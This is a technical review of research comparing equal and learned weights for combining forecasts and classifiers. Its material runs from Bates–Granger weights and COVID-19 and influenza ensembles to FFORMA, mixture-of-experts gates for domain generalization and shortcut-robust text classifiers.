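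*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than fifty years of research and describes equal weights beating learned ones in many settings. In Spyros Makridakis's first forecasting competition, which covered 1,001 time series, the simple average of the methods' forecasts beat the individual methods. In the second, the simple average also beat weights computed from the methods' past errors (Ankile and Krange, 2022, *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation*).

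### The optimal weight for two forecasts

Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for a pair of forecasts in 1969. Suppose both forecasts are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. The errors have variances σ₁² and σ₂² and covariance σ₁₂. If forecast 1 has weight w and forecast 2 has weight 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

V(w) = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)σ₁₂

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the optimal weight:

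w* = (σ₂² − σ₁₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂)

If two forecasts have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 1.5, the optimal weight on the first is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6, and the combined error variance is 0.36 × 1 + 0.16 × 1.5 = 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625. Compared with using the first forecast alone, equal weights achieve 94% of the variance reduction that optimal weights offer.

The same formula shows how accurate an estimated weight has to be. It can be rearranged as

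V(w) = V(w*) + (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2σ₁₂)(w − w*)²

In the example, the factor in brackets is 2.5, so a weight that is off by 0.1 adds 2.5 × 0.01 = 0.025, which cancels the advantage over equal weights. An estimated weight below 0.5 or above 0.7 therefore does worse than equal weights.

If errors are independent from one period to the next, least squares needs about 25 past periods before the fitted weight beats equal weights on average. It needs more data when the two forecasts are closer in quality. With error variances of 1 and 1.1, the optimal weight on the better forecast is 0.52, and least squares needs about 440 periods to break even. Each additional forecast adds a weight to estimate.

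Correlated errors make the weights much less stable. If the errors in the first example have a correlation of 0.9, the optimal weights are 1.35 and −0.35, and estimating them from 25 periods gives a standard error of about 0.36 instead of 0.10. Bates and Granger therefore also suggested a cruder rule that ignores correlations and weights each forecast in inverse proportion to its past squared error. Wang and colleagues report that later studies, with more series and more forecasts, found that this rule worked better than trying to account for the correlations.

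### Why fitted weights lose

Most explanations of the puzzle start from estimation error. Smith and Wallis studied the case where equal weights are optimal, so fitted weights differ from the optimum only through noise. They considered the resulting penalty small but sufficient to explain the puzzle. Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) restate this penalty in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* as roughly the average squared distance between the fitted and equal-weight forecasts. Claeskens and co-authors extended the argument by treating the weights as random. They showed that a combination of unbiased forecasts can then be biased and can have a larger variance than with fixed weights.

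Zischke and co-authors found that, in large samples, estimating the weights adds no bias or variability to the measured performance of the combination, and that all the variability comes from estimating the underlying models. Sample size helps reconcile this with the seemingly opposite result above. In the example with variances of 1 and 1.5, estimating the weight from n past periods adds about 0.6/n to the expected squared error. That increase is negligible at n = 10,000 but larger than the possible gain at n = 12.

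Hendry and Clements offered a different explanation, based on structural breaks, which are lasting changes in the process that generates the data. As Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015) summarise it in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, methods that aim for the optimal weights may do worse than a simple average when every candidate model is wrong in some way and the variables behind the forecasts undergo breaks. Suppose a break swaps the two error variances in the example, so that forecast 1 now has 1.5 and forecast 2 has 1. The old weight of 0.6 now gives an error variance of 0.70, while equal weights still give 0.625. Compared with equal weights, the fitted weight was better by 0.025 before the break and is worse by 0.075 after it, even though it was exactly right for the data it came from.

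Using only recent data limits the damage from a break but increases the estimation error. A forecaster who uses only the last 12 periods adapts quickly, but in this example 12 periods are too few to estimate even one weight well enough to beat equal weights.

Frazier and colleagues argue that the usual statistical tests also favour the simple method. These tests assume that equal weights are no worse and reject that assumption only on strong evidence. In one simulation the optimal weight was 0.25, far from the equal weight of 0.5, yet at every sample size below 1,000 the test detected the advantage of the fitted weights less than half the time. Frazier and colleagues prove that the smallest difference in weights the test can detect shrinks only with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

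They trace the problem to the usual practice of fitting the models first and the weights afterwards. Fitting both together restores the power of the test and, in their example with daily stock returns, removes the puzzle. Joint fitting, which resembles the training of the 1991 mixture of experts, is impossible when outside teams supply finished forecasts, as they do in epidemic forecasting. A weak test also explains only why researchers miss a real gain from fitted weights, not why fitted weights sometimes have larger errors than equal weights.

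Equal weights can also perform badly. Qian and colleagues give an example in which one forecast uses the true model and the other always predicts the historical average. When the predictable part of the outcome has the same variance as the noise, the average of the two forecasts has an expected squared error 25% higher than the true model's. They call this combining for adaptation, because the realistic goal is to match the best forecast. They use the term combining for improvement when the forecasts contain different information and a blend can beat all of them.

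The second goal, finding the best blend, adds more error than finding the best single forecast. For ten forecasts and 200 periods, it adds about 13 times as much in theory, ignoring constants. When one forecast is already as good as any blend, a method that aims for the best blend takes on this extra error with no benefit from blending.

Qian and colleagues also suspect that published results make the simple average look better than it is. Researchers usually screen out poor forecasts before comparing ways to combine the rest, and they tend not to emphasise the simple average when it does badly. Qian and colleagues treat the simple average as one more candidate forecast, so that a learned method can fall back on it.

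### COVID-19: the same method helped for deaths and hurt for cases

From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from many teams and combined them for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2022) report nearly two years of experiments with the weights given to the teams' forecasts in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*. Each forecast was a set of quantiles, which describe a range of possible outcomes and their probabilities. The researchers graded the forecasts with the weighted interval score, an error measure where lower is better.

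The untrained ensemble took the median of all forecasts at each quantile, which counts every team equally but limits the influence of outliers. Software errors and data anomalies sometimes produced absurd forecasts, and these occasionally caused serious failures in the equally weighted mean that the Hub used first. The Hub replaced the mean with the median in July 2020.

The trained ensemble gave forecaster m the weight

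wₘ = exp(−θ rₘ) / Σⱼ exp(−θ rⱼ)

where rₘ is the forecaster's recent error relative to a simple baseline. This is a softmax whose scores come from past performance instead of from the current input. The parameter θ works like the exponent η described earlier: zero gives equal weights, and larger values favour the forecasters with the smallest errors. Each week the researchers chose the θ that would have worked best over the training window. Having only one number to fit keeps estimation error low even with many forecasters.

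During development, training improved forecasts of both cases and deaths. The researchers then fixed the settings, with the ten best forecasters and a 12-week window, and tested the method on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. Training still improved forecasts of deaths but made forecasts of cases worse.

The difference arose because good forecasters of deaths stayed accurate for longer than good forecasters of cases. Reported cases rise before deaths do, so a model can use them to anticipate changes in deaths, and a few models did this consistently well. Cases had no such early signal. In July 2021, a model called Karlen-pypm was the only one to predict rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. It kept predicting growth as the wave receded, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. The trained ensemble raised the model's weight just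 as its accuracy collapsed. Much the same happened with another model in the Omicron wave of January 2022.

Ray and colleagues also computed the weights that would have been best each week in hindsight. These weights were only weakly related from one week to the next, so even knowing last week's best weights exactly would have been little help in choosing this week's.

Limiting the weight given to any one forecaster reduced the loss of accuracy. For case forecasts, the best limits were around 0.2 to 0.3, and most of the improvement came near the peaks of waves. This finding came after the data had been seen, so it is weaker evidence than the planned test. The Hub adopted a limit of 0.3 in January 2022.

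In Europe, the trained ensembles, with weights fitted to European forecasts, did worse than the untrained median for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so choosing ten forecasters overall left many countries with only a few. Ray and colleagues suspect this contributed to the result but did not test a corrected version.

Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, found that the Hub's equally weighted ensemble forecast deaths more accurately over 79 weeks than any of the models that contributed to it. That period ended in October 2021, just before the Hub switched to trained weights for deaths.

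### Influenza: a different winner each season

The CDC has since tested the same weight formula on influenza. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, combined forecasts of hospital admissions up to three weeks ahead. They had 26 component forecasts in the 2022–23 season, 30 in 2023–24 and 37 in 2024–25, though not all were available every week. They fitted the weights to the previous 2, 4 or 6 weeks, capped each weight at 0.3, and combined the forecasts with a weighted median or a weighted mean.

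The table shows each trained ensemble's error for national admissions, divided by that of the untrained median. Values below 1 mean that training helped.

| Trained ensemble | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
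| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In each of the three seasons, at least one trained ensemble beat the untrained median, but no single ensemble did so in all three. Someone who had chosen the 6-week median after its good results in the first two seasons would have done 8% worse than the untrained median in the third. The best ensemble of 2024–25, the 2-week mean, had more than twice the untrained median's error in 2022–23.

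A win by at least one of six trained ensembles is also weak evidence that training helps, because some of the apparent benefit can come from picking the winner after seeing the results, as with an oracle gap.

Training did better on state and territory forecasts than on national ones. The 2-week median had relative errors of 0.87, 0.97 and 0.96 over the three seasons, and the 2-week mean had 0.89, 0.98 and 0.96, so both beat the untrained median in every season. These results draw on many locations, whereas the national results depend on a single series observed for 14 to 23 weeks per season. But outbreaks in different states rise and fall together, so three seasons provide only a few independent tests.

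Frutos and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the untrained median may be the better choice for now. It has been stable for both COVID-19 and influenza, while no trained ensemble has been consistently better across seasons and at both geographic levels. The submitted models also change from year to year, so last season's weights cannot be reused, and trained ensembles are unavailable until enough weeks of new forecasts have accumulated.

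They think shorter windows may suit seasons like 2024–25, which had several peaks and changed rapidly, and longer ones may suit steadier seasons. But a forecaster has to choose the window before knowing what kind of season it will be. Other methods update the weights after every observation and guarantee a limit on regret, the total loss beyond that of the best fixed choice. Ray and colleagues consider it most promising to let the weights vary with conditions such as the recent trend in cases, as a gate's weights do, at least for models with a record covering several waves.

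### FFORMA: weights that depend on the series

A gate of this kind came second in M4, the fourth Makridakis competition, in which entrants forecast 100,000 time series from areas such as finance, industry and demographics. The gate, described in *FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2020), used features of each series to set the weights of nine standard forecasting methods.

The 42 features summarise a series' history with numbers such as the strength of its trend, the strength of its seasonal pattern and how closely successive values are related. *Improving Accuracy Without Losing Interpretability* (2022) sets out the training procedure:

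1. Split each series into an earlier and a later part.
2. Compute the features from the earlier part.
3. Fit every forecasting method to the earlier part and measure its loss on the later part.
4. Train a gate on all the series together to turn features into weights that minimise the total weighted loss, Σₙ Σₘ wₘ(xₙ) Lₘₙ.

Here xₙ is the list of features for series n, and Lₘₙ is the loss of method m on that series. The gate is an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, and a softmax turns its scores into weights.

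Like the expected-error loss that Jacobs and colleagues considered for the mixture of experts, this loss scores each method separately, so it doesn't account for how errors can cancel in a blend. For the two forecasts with variances of 1 and 1.5, the loss would be w + 1.5(1 − w), which is lowest at w = 1, although the best blend has w = 0.6. Training therefore moves the gate towards a single method for each kind of series, and the weights stay spread out only if training stops before the scores become extreme.

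Entrants' scores, called OWA, combine two standard error measures, and lower is better. FFORMA scored 0.838, compared with 0.821 for the winner and 0.897 for the best single method. Ankile and Krange report that FFORMA's error was 14% lower than that of a simple average of the same nine methods. They also list a "simple average" with a score of 1.040, which would make the margin 19%, but only the 14% figure compares combinations of the same methods.

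Even the 14% gain reflects the pool of methods as much as the gate. Wang and colleagues report that the median of four simple forecasting methods, with no learned weights, took sixth place. It finished only 0.010, or about 1%, behind FFORMA, which came second. Much of FFORMA's advantage over the nine-method average may therefore have come from reducing the influence of poor methods, which a person can also do by leaving them out. This fits Qian and colleagues' point that screening makes equal weights look good.

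FFORMA's weights were also far from the best possible. On one of the two error measures, FFORMA scored 1.551 and the best single method scored 1.696. Ankile and Krange calculated that choosing the best of the nine methods for each series in hindsight would have scored 1.053, and the best blend 0.944. FFORMA therefore closed about 19% of the gap between the best single method and the best blend. Some of that gap is due to chance, so no gate could close it all.

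### How new the test series were

The M4 result is little evidence of how the gate would perform on a new source. *An Accurate and Fully-Automated Ensemble Model for Weekly Time Series Forecasting* (2020) describes how FFORMA learns from the final stretch of every available series, then forecasts the next values of those same series. Kang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Forecast with Forecasts*, did the same with their variant of FFORMA, training a separate gate for yearly, monthly and other series. For a monthly series, the gate learned from the last 18 months of known data and was tested on the following 18 months. The test values were new, but they came from the same sources in the same proportions.

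This setting also avoids much of the estimation error that affects epidemic forecasts. FFORMA could learn from 100,000 series which methods suit strongly seasonal data, whereas the COVID-19 ensemble had to estimate which teams were currently reliable from 12 weeks of results. A link between seasonality and a forecasting method is likely to last longer than one team's run of good results.

FFORMA's features may be less suitable for a different collection of series. *FRANS* (2022) points out that FFORMA, and arguably its feature set, was designed with the M3 and M4 competition series in mind, and replaces the 42 features with 16 learned by a neural network. Kang and colleagues add that features describe past patterns, which may change, and that short series may contain too little data to estimate the features. They instead give the gate the differences between the methods' forecasts. Eight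 methods produce 28 pairwise differences, and on M4 this gate performed about as well as gates that use large sets of historical features.

Li, Li and Kang (2023), in *Forecasting large collections of time series*, stress that the training series must be diverse for results to generalise, and they describe ways to simulate series with patterns missing from the real data. Simulation can fill gaps in the range of features, but the best method for a simulated series may not be the best for a real one with the same features.

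Unlike the linear gates in the previous section, a gate made of decision trees does not give ever more extreme weights as a feature grows, because its scores stop changing once the feature passes the last split in the trees. A series with a far stronger trend than any in training gets the same weights as one just beyond that split, though those weights may not suit it.

The closest thing to a test across sources is a comparison of ways to combine forecasts by Gastinger and co-authors, which Wang and colleagues summarise. It covered series from the M3, M4 and M5 competitions and a database of US economic statistics. The best method differed between sources, and simple averages brought larger gains on average than the more complex methods.

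## Image and text classifiers trained on separate domains

Most of the forecasting studies tested their weights on later data from the same sources. Researchers who build image and text classifiers more often hold out a whole source, or domain. They train on the other domains, test on the held-out one, and repeat this until each domain has been held out. In these leave-one-domain-out tests, none of the experts has been trained on the test domain.

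### A domain classifier as the gate

*Best Sources Forward* (Mancini, Rota Bulò and colleagues, 2018) presents an early deep-learning system that uses a domain classifier as its gate. The network has one classifier per source domain, and these classifiers share all layers except the last. The domain classifier is a separate branch that outputs the weights wⱼ(x), one probability per source.

Every training image has a domain label, so the domain classifier can learn by supervised training. The training loss is the error of the blended output plus 0.5 times the domain classifier's error. As the domain classifier improves, the weights approach 1 for the classifier trained on the image's own domain and 0 for the others. The gradient that reaches each classifier is proportional to its weight, so a cartoon then changes only the cartoon classifier's own layer. A domain with few images can therefore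 end up with a poor classifier.

To prevent this, Mancini and colleagues replace the weights with 1/N at random during training, with probability α, where N is the number of sources. Every classifier then learns from every source some of the time. The output becomes

z(x) = (1 − α) Σⱼ wⱼ(x) fⱼ(x) + (α/N) Σⱼ fⱼ(x)

With three sources and their chosen α of 0.25, a weight of 1 becomes 0.83 and a weight of 0 becomes 0.08, so the change also limits the damage from a confident mistake.

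The domain classifier computes the weights in the same way for an image from an unseen domain, even though no expert was trained on that domain. The design therefore relies on new domains resembling mixtures of old ones. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization for Activity Recognition via Adaptive Feature Fusion*, state this assumption for a system that recognises activities such as walking from wearable sensors. They expect a weighted combination of the training data to represent a new person, because people share body shapes and styles of movement.

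The assumption holds almost literally for rotated digits. Mancini and colleagues rotated handwritten digits by 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 or 75 degrees and treated each angle as a domain. The domain classifier assigned most images from a held-out angle to the nearest training angles. Accuracy was between 95.0% and 95.9% on the four middle angles, but only 85.6% at 0 degrees and 84.3% at 75, where all the training angles lie on one side.

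### What the learned weights added

A harder test uses PACS, a collection of photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. The table shows Mancini and colleagues' accuracy on each held-out domain when they did not fine-tune the shared layers, along with the averages of the four scores.

| Held-out domain | Learned weights (α = 0) | Mixture (α = 0.25) | Equal weights (α = 1) |
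|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 65.2% | 64.1% | 63.0% |
| Cartoon | 54.5% | 60.6% | 60.1% |
| Photo | 90.7% | 90.4% | 90.5% |
| Sketch | 52.4% | 49.4% | 47.5% |
| Average | 65.7% | 66.1% | 65.3% |

Learned weights beat equal weights by only 0.4 points on average, with a gain of 4.9 points on sketches and a loss of 5.6 on cartoons. Mancini and colleagues write that α = 0 was best on average, but α = 0.25 has a slightly higher average in their own scores. The averages are too close to rank the three settings, given only four domains and such uneven differences.

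Changing α also changes how the classifiers learn, so the comparison does not use frozen experts. If the last layers are linear, their equally weighted average is also a linear layer, so the α = 1 column shows what a single classifier trained on the pooled sources would achieve.

When the whole network was fine-tuned, the design with α = 0.25 reached 70.3%, compared with 67.1% for an ordinary network of the same type trained on the pooled data. The largest gain on a single domain was 6.0 points, again on sketches. Mancini and colleagues took the pooled network's score from an earlier paper and gave no fine-tuned result for equal weights, so it is unknown how much of the 3.2-point gain came from the gate.

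### Selecting won on familiar datasets, averaging on new ones

Choi, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-Agnostic Few-Shot Classification by Learning Disparate Modulators*, compared selection with averaging on both familiar and new domains. They used eight image datasets, including aircraft, textures, traffic signs and handwritten characters. In each task, the system received five labelled examples of each of five classes, then classified further images. The classes were always new to the system, even when the dataset was familiar.

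The experts shared a base network, and each added small adjustment layers trained on one dataset. A selection network used the average embedding of a task's labelled examples to choose one expert for the whole task. It was trained to predict which expert would have the lowest loss on the task's other images, even if that expert had been trained on a different dataset from the one the task came from. The alternative was to average the class probabilities of all the experts.

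| Test datasets | Select one expert | Average all experts |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 74.5% | 69.2% |
| Unseen | 61.7% | 63.2% |

Selection's advantage on familiar datasets came from four of the eight, where it led averaging by 20.0 points on aircraft, 13.6 on traffic signs, 7.0 on the object dataset CIFAR-100 and 3.3 on handwritten characters. On the other four, the methods were nearly level or averaging was ahead. Averaging led on all eight unseen datasets, although by only 0.02 points on ImageNet. The experts were not fine-tuned further on each task for these scores. With fine-tuning, Choi and colleagues again found that selection did better on familiar datasets and averaging on unseen ones.

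The selection network's training helps explain the reversal. Each training task came from a dataset that had its own specialist in the pool, so the network was never trained on tasks from a dataset without one. The pool also included the unadjusted base network, which could have served as a fallback. But on unseen datasets, selection scored 61.7%, the same as a linear classifier fitted on top of that base network.

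On familiar datasets, selection's lead over averaging grew from 0.1 points with two sources to 5.3 with eight, as one would expect, since an equal average gives the suitable expert a smaller share as more experts are added. On unseen datasets, an average of networks trained independently, without a shared base, scored only 57.7%, so averaging is not always a safe choice.

### Four ways to weight text classifiers

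Wright and Augenstein (2020), in *Transformer Based Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, made a similar comparison for text. One task was to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews in four product categories, and the other was to identify rumours in tweets about five news events. Each expert started as a copy of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and learned from one category or event. They compared four ways of setting the weights:

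- Plain averaging counts every expert equally, along with a model trained on all the sources.
- Tuned averaging tries random sets of fixed weights and keeps the set that does best on validation data.
- A domain classifier weights each expert by the probability that the text came from its source.
- Attention compares the shared model's representation of the text with each expert's representation and turns the similarities into weights.

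The table shows accuracy for reviews and F1 for tweets. F1 balances missed rumours against false alarms. The validation scores are for text from the training domains.

| Method | Reviews, new category | Reviews, validation | Rumours, new event | Rumours, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, pooled data | 89.5 | 91.7 | 62.3 | 82.4 |
| Plain average, separate training | 90.0 | 92.7 | 62.2 | 82.8 |
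| Tuned average, separate training | 90.0 | 92.6 | 61.9 | 82.5 |
| Plain average, joint training | 89.9 | 92.2 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Attention, joint training | 89.6 | 92.0 | 62.2 | 83.3 |
| Domain classifier | 88.8 | 89.8 | 63.8 | 84.6 |

The fairest comparisons are between methods that train their experts in the same way. Tuned averaging did no better than plain averaging when the experts were trained separately, and attention did worse than plain averaging when they were trained jointly. Wright and Augenstein list tuned averaging among the best methods for rumours in their text, but its score on new events is the lowest in the table.

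For rumours, the domain classifier was 1.1 points ahead of the best plain average on validation data from familiar events, but 0.3 points behind on new events. The deficit would have been larger without a shooting in Ottawa, where the domain classifier was 8.2 points ahead. It was behind on the other four events. Its experts were also trained differently and had no shared model beside them, so these gaps can't be attributed to the gate alone.

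A lack of training on new domains cannot fully explain why attention performed worse. Joint training treated one source as new in each batch and combined only the other sources' experts. So, unlike Choi and colleagues' selection network, the attention gate was trained on text whose own domain's expert was left out.

Wright and Augenstein suggest that the experts were too similar for the weights to matter much. With two labels, different weights can change the answer only where the experts disagree, because if every expert gives a review a probability above 0.5 of being positive, so does every weighted average. On unseen product categories, the DistilBERT experts agreed with each other much more than experts built from small convolutional networks. Wright and Augenstein think this may be because extensive pretraining leaves little for each expert to change. The convolutional experts disagreed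 more, so the weights could change more answers, but these experts were also less accurate, with an overall score of 78.8% on the reviews.

### Reading the experts' outputs

A domain classifier uses the input but not the experts' outputs. *Fusing Models with Complementary Expertise* (Wang, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2023) describes Fusion of Experts, a method that runs every expert, as RAGCompass does, and gives the outputs to a small network called the fuser. For classification, the fuser predicts the class directly from the experts' class probabilities, without the original input. It has no explicit membership weights and can choose a class that no expert ranked first.

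The experts' outputs contain some information about which domain an input came from. If the domains have different proportions of each class, the experts' typical predictions also differ between domains. The outputs also show which experts disagree and how confident they are, so the fuser can learn to correct recurring mistakes.

Suppose an expert trained without whales assigns a whale a probability of 0.9 for fish and 0.1 for aquatic mammal. An expert trained on whales assigns 0.2 and 0.8. Weighting the two equally gives fish a probability of 0.55, and picking the more confident expert also gives fish. A fuser trained on labelled examples of this pattern can learn to predict aquatic mammal.

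Wang and colleagues use Fano's inequality to limit how well a selector can do from the outputs alone:

P(wrong expert) ≥ (H − I − log 2) / log(K − 1)

Here H is the uncertainty about which of K experts is best, and I is the information the outputs carry about which one it is. With 20 experts that are equally likely to be best, H is log 20, or about 3.0. The selector must then be wrong at least 44% of the time if I is 1, and at least 10% of the time if I is 2.

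They tested the fuser with 20 image classifiers, each trained on 30 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. The task was to place each image in one of 20 broader groups, such as aquatic mammals.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy of a single expert | 50.0% |
| Most confident expert for each image | 74.1% |
| Equal weights | 76.6% |
| Fuser | 82.1% |
| Oracle that picks an expert trained on the image's class | 87.6% |

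The fuser closed half the gap between equal weights and the oracle. Picking the most confident expert did worse than equal weights, which fits Wang and colleagues' warning that confidence can be misleading on data an expert has not seen. The fuser learned from 10,000 labelled images with the same mix of classes as the test images, so this result applies to familiar domains.

For language models, the fuser takes internal embeddings as input instead of class probabilities and is trained to predict the home expert. On four sentiment datasets, which included poems and financial tweets, its predictions were correct 99.1% of the time. Embeddings from a single expert were almost as useful as embeddings from all four. The fuser is effectively a domain classifier here, and the domains are easy to tell apart.

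Wang and colleagues also tested new domains, using 15 language models and exam questions in 57 subjects. Leaving five subjects out of the fuser's training reduced its average accuracy on them from 61.9% to 60.4%. The 15 models averaged 50.6% on the same subjects, a weak baseline because two of them scored close to chance over the whole exam. They report no score on the five subjects for equal weights or the best single model. The shift was also mild, since world history stayed in training while European and US history were left out.

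A fuser that needs every expert's output has to run every expert. To reduce the computation, Wang and colleagues run the experts one at a time. After each one, they find validation examples that produced similar outputs and use them to estimate whether another expert would reduce the error enough to justify the extra computation. On the CIFAR-100 task, this method matched the accuracy of all 20 experts while running 37.5% of them.

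### Experts that share features across some domains

The older image results are now mainly of historical interest, because pretrained networks have gained far more accuracy than any gate added to them. The pooled network that Mancini and colleagues used for comparison scored 67.1% on PACS. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, report 86.2% for a newer network trained on pooled data.

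Nguyen and colleagues developed their own system, MESSI, in response to methods that look for invariant features, which have the same distribution within each class in every domain. They argue that requiring invariance can discard useful information. In their example, one feature equals the label in domains 1 and 2 and is noise in domains 3 and 4, while a second feature does the reverse. An invariant representation cannot keep both features, but two experts can if each handles only the two domains where its feature matches the label.

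The argument assumes we know which pair an input belongs to. Suppose labels and noise are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The two features then have the same joint distribution in all four domains, so a gate that uses only those features cannot distinguish the pairs. When the features agree, the label is certain, and when they disagree, both labels are equally likely. If both pairs are equally common, no such gate can yield the correct label more than 75% of the time, which equal weights also achieve. A router needs another cue, such as visual style, and that cue must stay reliable in the new domain.

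MESSI has six experts and a router that takes image features as input. During training, the router's weights also determine which domains each expert learns similar features for. If an expert receives a lot of weight for dogs in both photos and cartoons, the loss pushes its features for those two groups together. Other loss terms concentrate each image's weights on fewer experts, spread the images among the experts and keep the experts different from one another.

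On PACS, MESSI reached 90.9% accuracy. The same architecture trained only to classify reached 89.1%, so the additional loss terms contributed 1.8 of the 4.7 points MESSI gained over the pooled network. Forcing every expert to align all the domains lowered accuracy to 87.1%.

Nguyen and colleagues do not report a test with the routing replaced by equal weights. Their closest test removed the term that sharpens the weights, and that version scored 87.1%. The average entropy of its weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, was 0.53, compared with 0.007 for the full system. Equal weights over six experts would have an entropy of 1.79, so this version was still far from equal weighting. Its experts also trained differently, so the lost accuracy does not measure the effect of the gate alone.

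Another of their measurements raises doubts about how much the full system routes inputs between experts. The standard deviation of the six experts' average weights on PACS was 0.36, which is possible only if one expert receives about 90% of the total weight or more. This is hard to reconcile with their account of balanced experts that specialise by class. It also makes that expert, used alone, another baseline worth testing.

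### A gate that practised on unfamiliar images

In *Not All Layers Are Equal*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe (2026) trained a gate on examples of unfamiliar inputs to detect images that belong to none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The experts are different ways of reading one frozen model, CLIP, which matches images with text.

CLIP processes an image in successive layers. At each layer, the method measures how strongly the image matches its best-fitting class name, and a low score suggests an unfamiliar image. Each expert averages the scores from a subset of layers that always includes the last one. With twelve layers and at most nine in each subset, there are 1,981 possible experts. A small router uses image features to pick one expert. The final system averages the scores from five such routers.

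The best expert for each training image is the one that places it furthest above the expert's threshold if the image is familiar, or furthest below if it is unfamiliar. Many experts are nearly tied, so the router learns from the best 32 instead of only the top one.

The table shows the false-positive rate, which is the share of unfamiliar images that the system accepts when it is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

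| How the layers are chosen | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Last layer only | 45.6% |
| One subset for all images, chosen on the training outliers | 34.6% |
| The expert with the highest score for each image | 28.9% |
| Learned router | 18.9% |
| Oracle that uses the test labels | 7.1% |

The router closed 57% of the gap between the single fixed subset and the oracle. Its false-positive rate averaged 19.9% with new random seeds, so the result does not depend on a lucky seed.

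The router trained on four images from each ImageNet class and 5,078 images from Wikimedia Commons labelled as unfamiliar. De la Jara and colleagues chose search terms for the Commons images that were at least two steps away from every ImageNet class in WordNet, a database of word meanings. None of the training images came from the four test collections of unfamiliar images, which cover plants and animals, scenes and textures, but the familiar classes were the same in training and testing.

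The router's false-positive rate depended heavily on the training outliers. It was 23.7% when the best existing dataset replaced the Commons images, 26.7% with crops from the ImageNet training images, and 27.4% with synthetic outliers. All three rates are below the best score rule's 28.9%, but the router's lead over that rule shrinks from ten points with the Commons images to 1.5 points with synthetic outliers.

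The router's lead also varied between test collections. On textures, the router wrongly accepted 28.0% of unfamiliar images, compared with 25.5% for an earlier method that combines the same layers for every image.

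## Classifiers that rely on shortcuts: replacing or correcting the gate after a shift

A held-out domain usually looks different from the training domains, but in other shifts the inputs look familiar and only the link between a feature and the label has changed. A shortcut is a feature that is easy to learn and predicts the label in the training data, but stops predicting it after such a shift. In MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs that share most of their words tend to be entailments, so a classifier can score well by checking for shared words. It may then wrongly decide that "the judge thanked the lawyer" entails "the lawyer thanked the judge".

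A gate trained on such data learns to give more weight to the experts that use the shortcut. Suppose expert A relies on shared words, while experts B and C rely on word order. On training pairs with many shared words, A gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, and B and C give it 0.8. With equal weights, A's responsibility is 0.37, slightly above its weight of 0.33, so training raises A's weight on these pairs for as long as A fits them best. Suppose this weight reaches 0.9, leaving 0.05 each for B and C.

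In a new collection, pairs that share many words are no longer cases of entailment. A now gives the correct label a probability of 0.05, while B and C still give it 0.8. Combining the models with the learned weights gives the correct label a probability of only 0.125, whereas equal weights give it 0.55. The gate cannot distinguish the new pairs from those on which A did best.

### Training experts to use different features

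In *Not Eliminate but Aggregate*, Honda, Oka and colleagues (2024) train a gate in the usual way for familiar data, then replace the weights it assigns to the experts at test time. The experts and gate are small final layers on top of BERT, a pretrained language model. Replacing the weights can help only if the experts rely on different features, so Honda and colleagues add a penalty on the gate's weights to the classification loss.

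The penalty compares the weights of each pair of inputs in a training batch. The similarity of inputs x and x′ is Σₖ wₖ(x) wₖ(x′), which is 1 if both have all their weight on the same expert and 0 if they have no expert in common. Training lowers these similarities, except the eight highest for each input, so that groups of inputs can still share an expert. A penalty that only balances the load would not have the same effect, because the load is balanced both when two inputs each have weights of 0.5 and 0.5, which gives a similarity of 0.5, and when each goes to a different expert, which gives a similarity of 0.

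This loss does not refer to features. Honda and colleagues assume that inputs sent to different experts also differ in their features, and that the experts come to rely on those differences. Their evidence is mixed. When a set of inputs had one dominant shortcut, one or a few experts received most of the weight, and different phrases sometimes went to different experts. But the phrases "did not", "does not" and "to be" went to the same expert, and "united states" had no dominant expert.

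### The risk argument for equal and worst-case weights

The replacement weights come from decision theory. Suppose the true label probabilities are a mixture of the experts' predictions. If pₖ(y|x) is the probability that expert k gives to label y, a classifier that answers y is wrong with probability

1 − Σₖ wₖ(x) pₖ(y|x)

When the correct weights are known, the best answer is the label with the highest weighted probability, but after a shift they are unknown. Honda and colleagues derive equal weights by assuming all the experts are equally good. Because the error is linear in the weights, equal weights also minimise the expected error whenever there is no reason to expect a higher weight for one expert than for another.

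Their worst-case rule prepares for the most damaging weights instead. Whatever label the classifier chooses, the error is highest if all the weight belongs to the expert that gives this label the lowest probability. The rule therefore finds each label's lowest probability among the experts and picks the label for which it is highest:

y* = argmax over y of minₖ pₖ(y|x)

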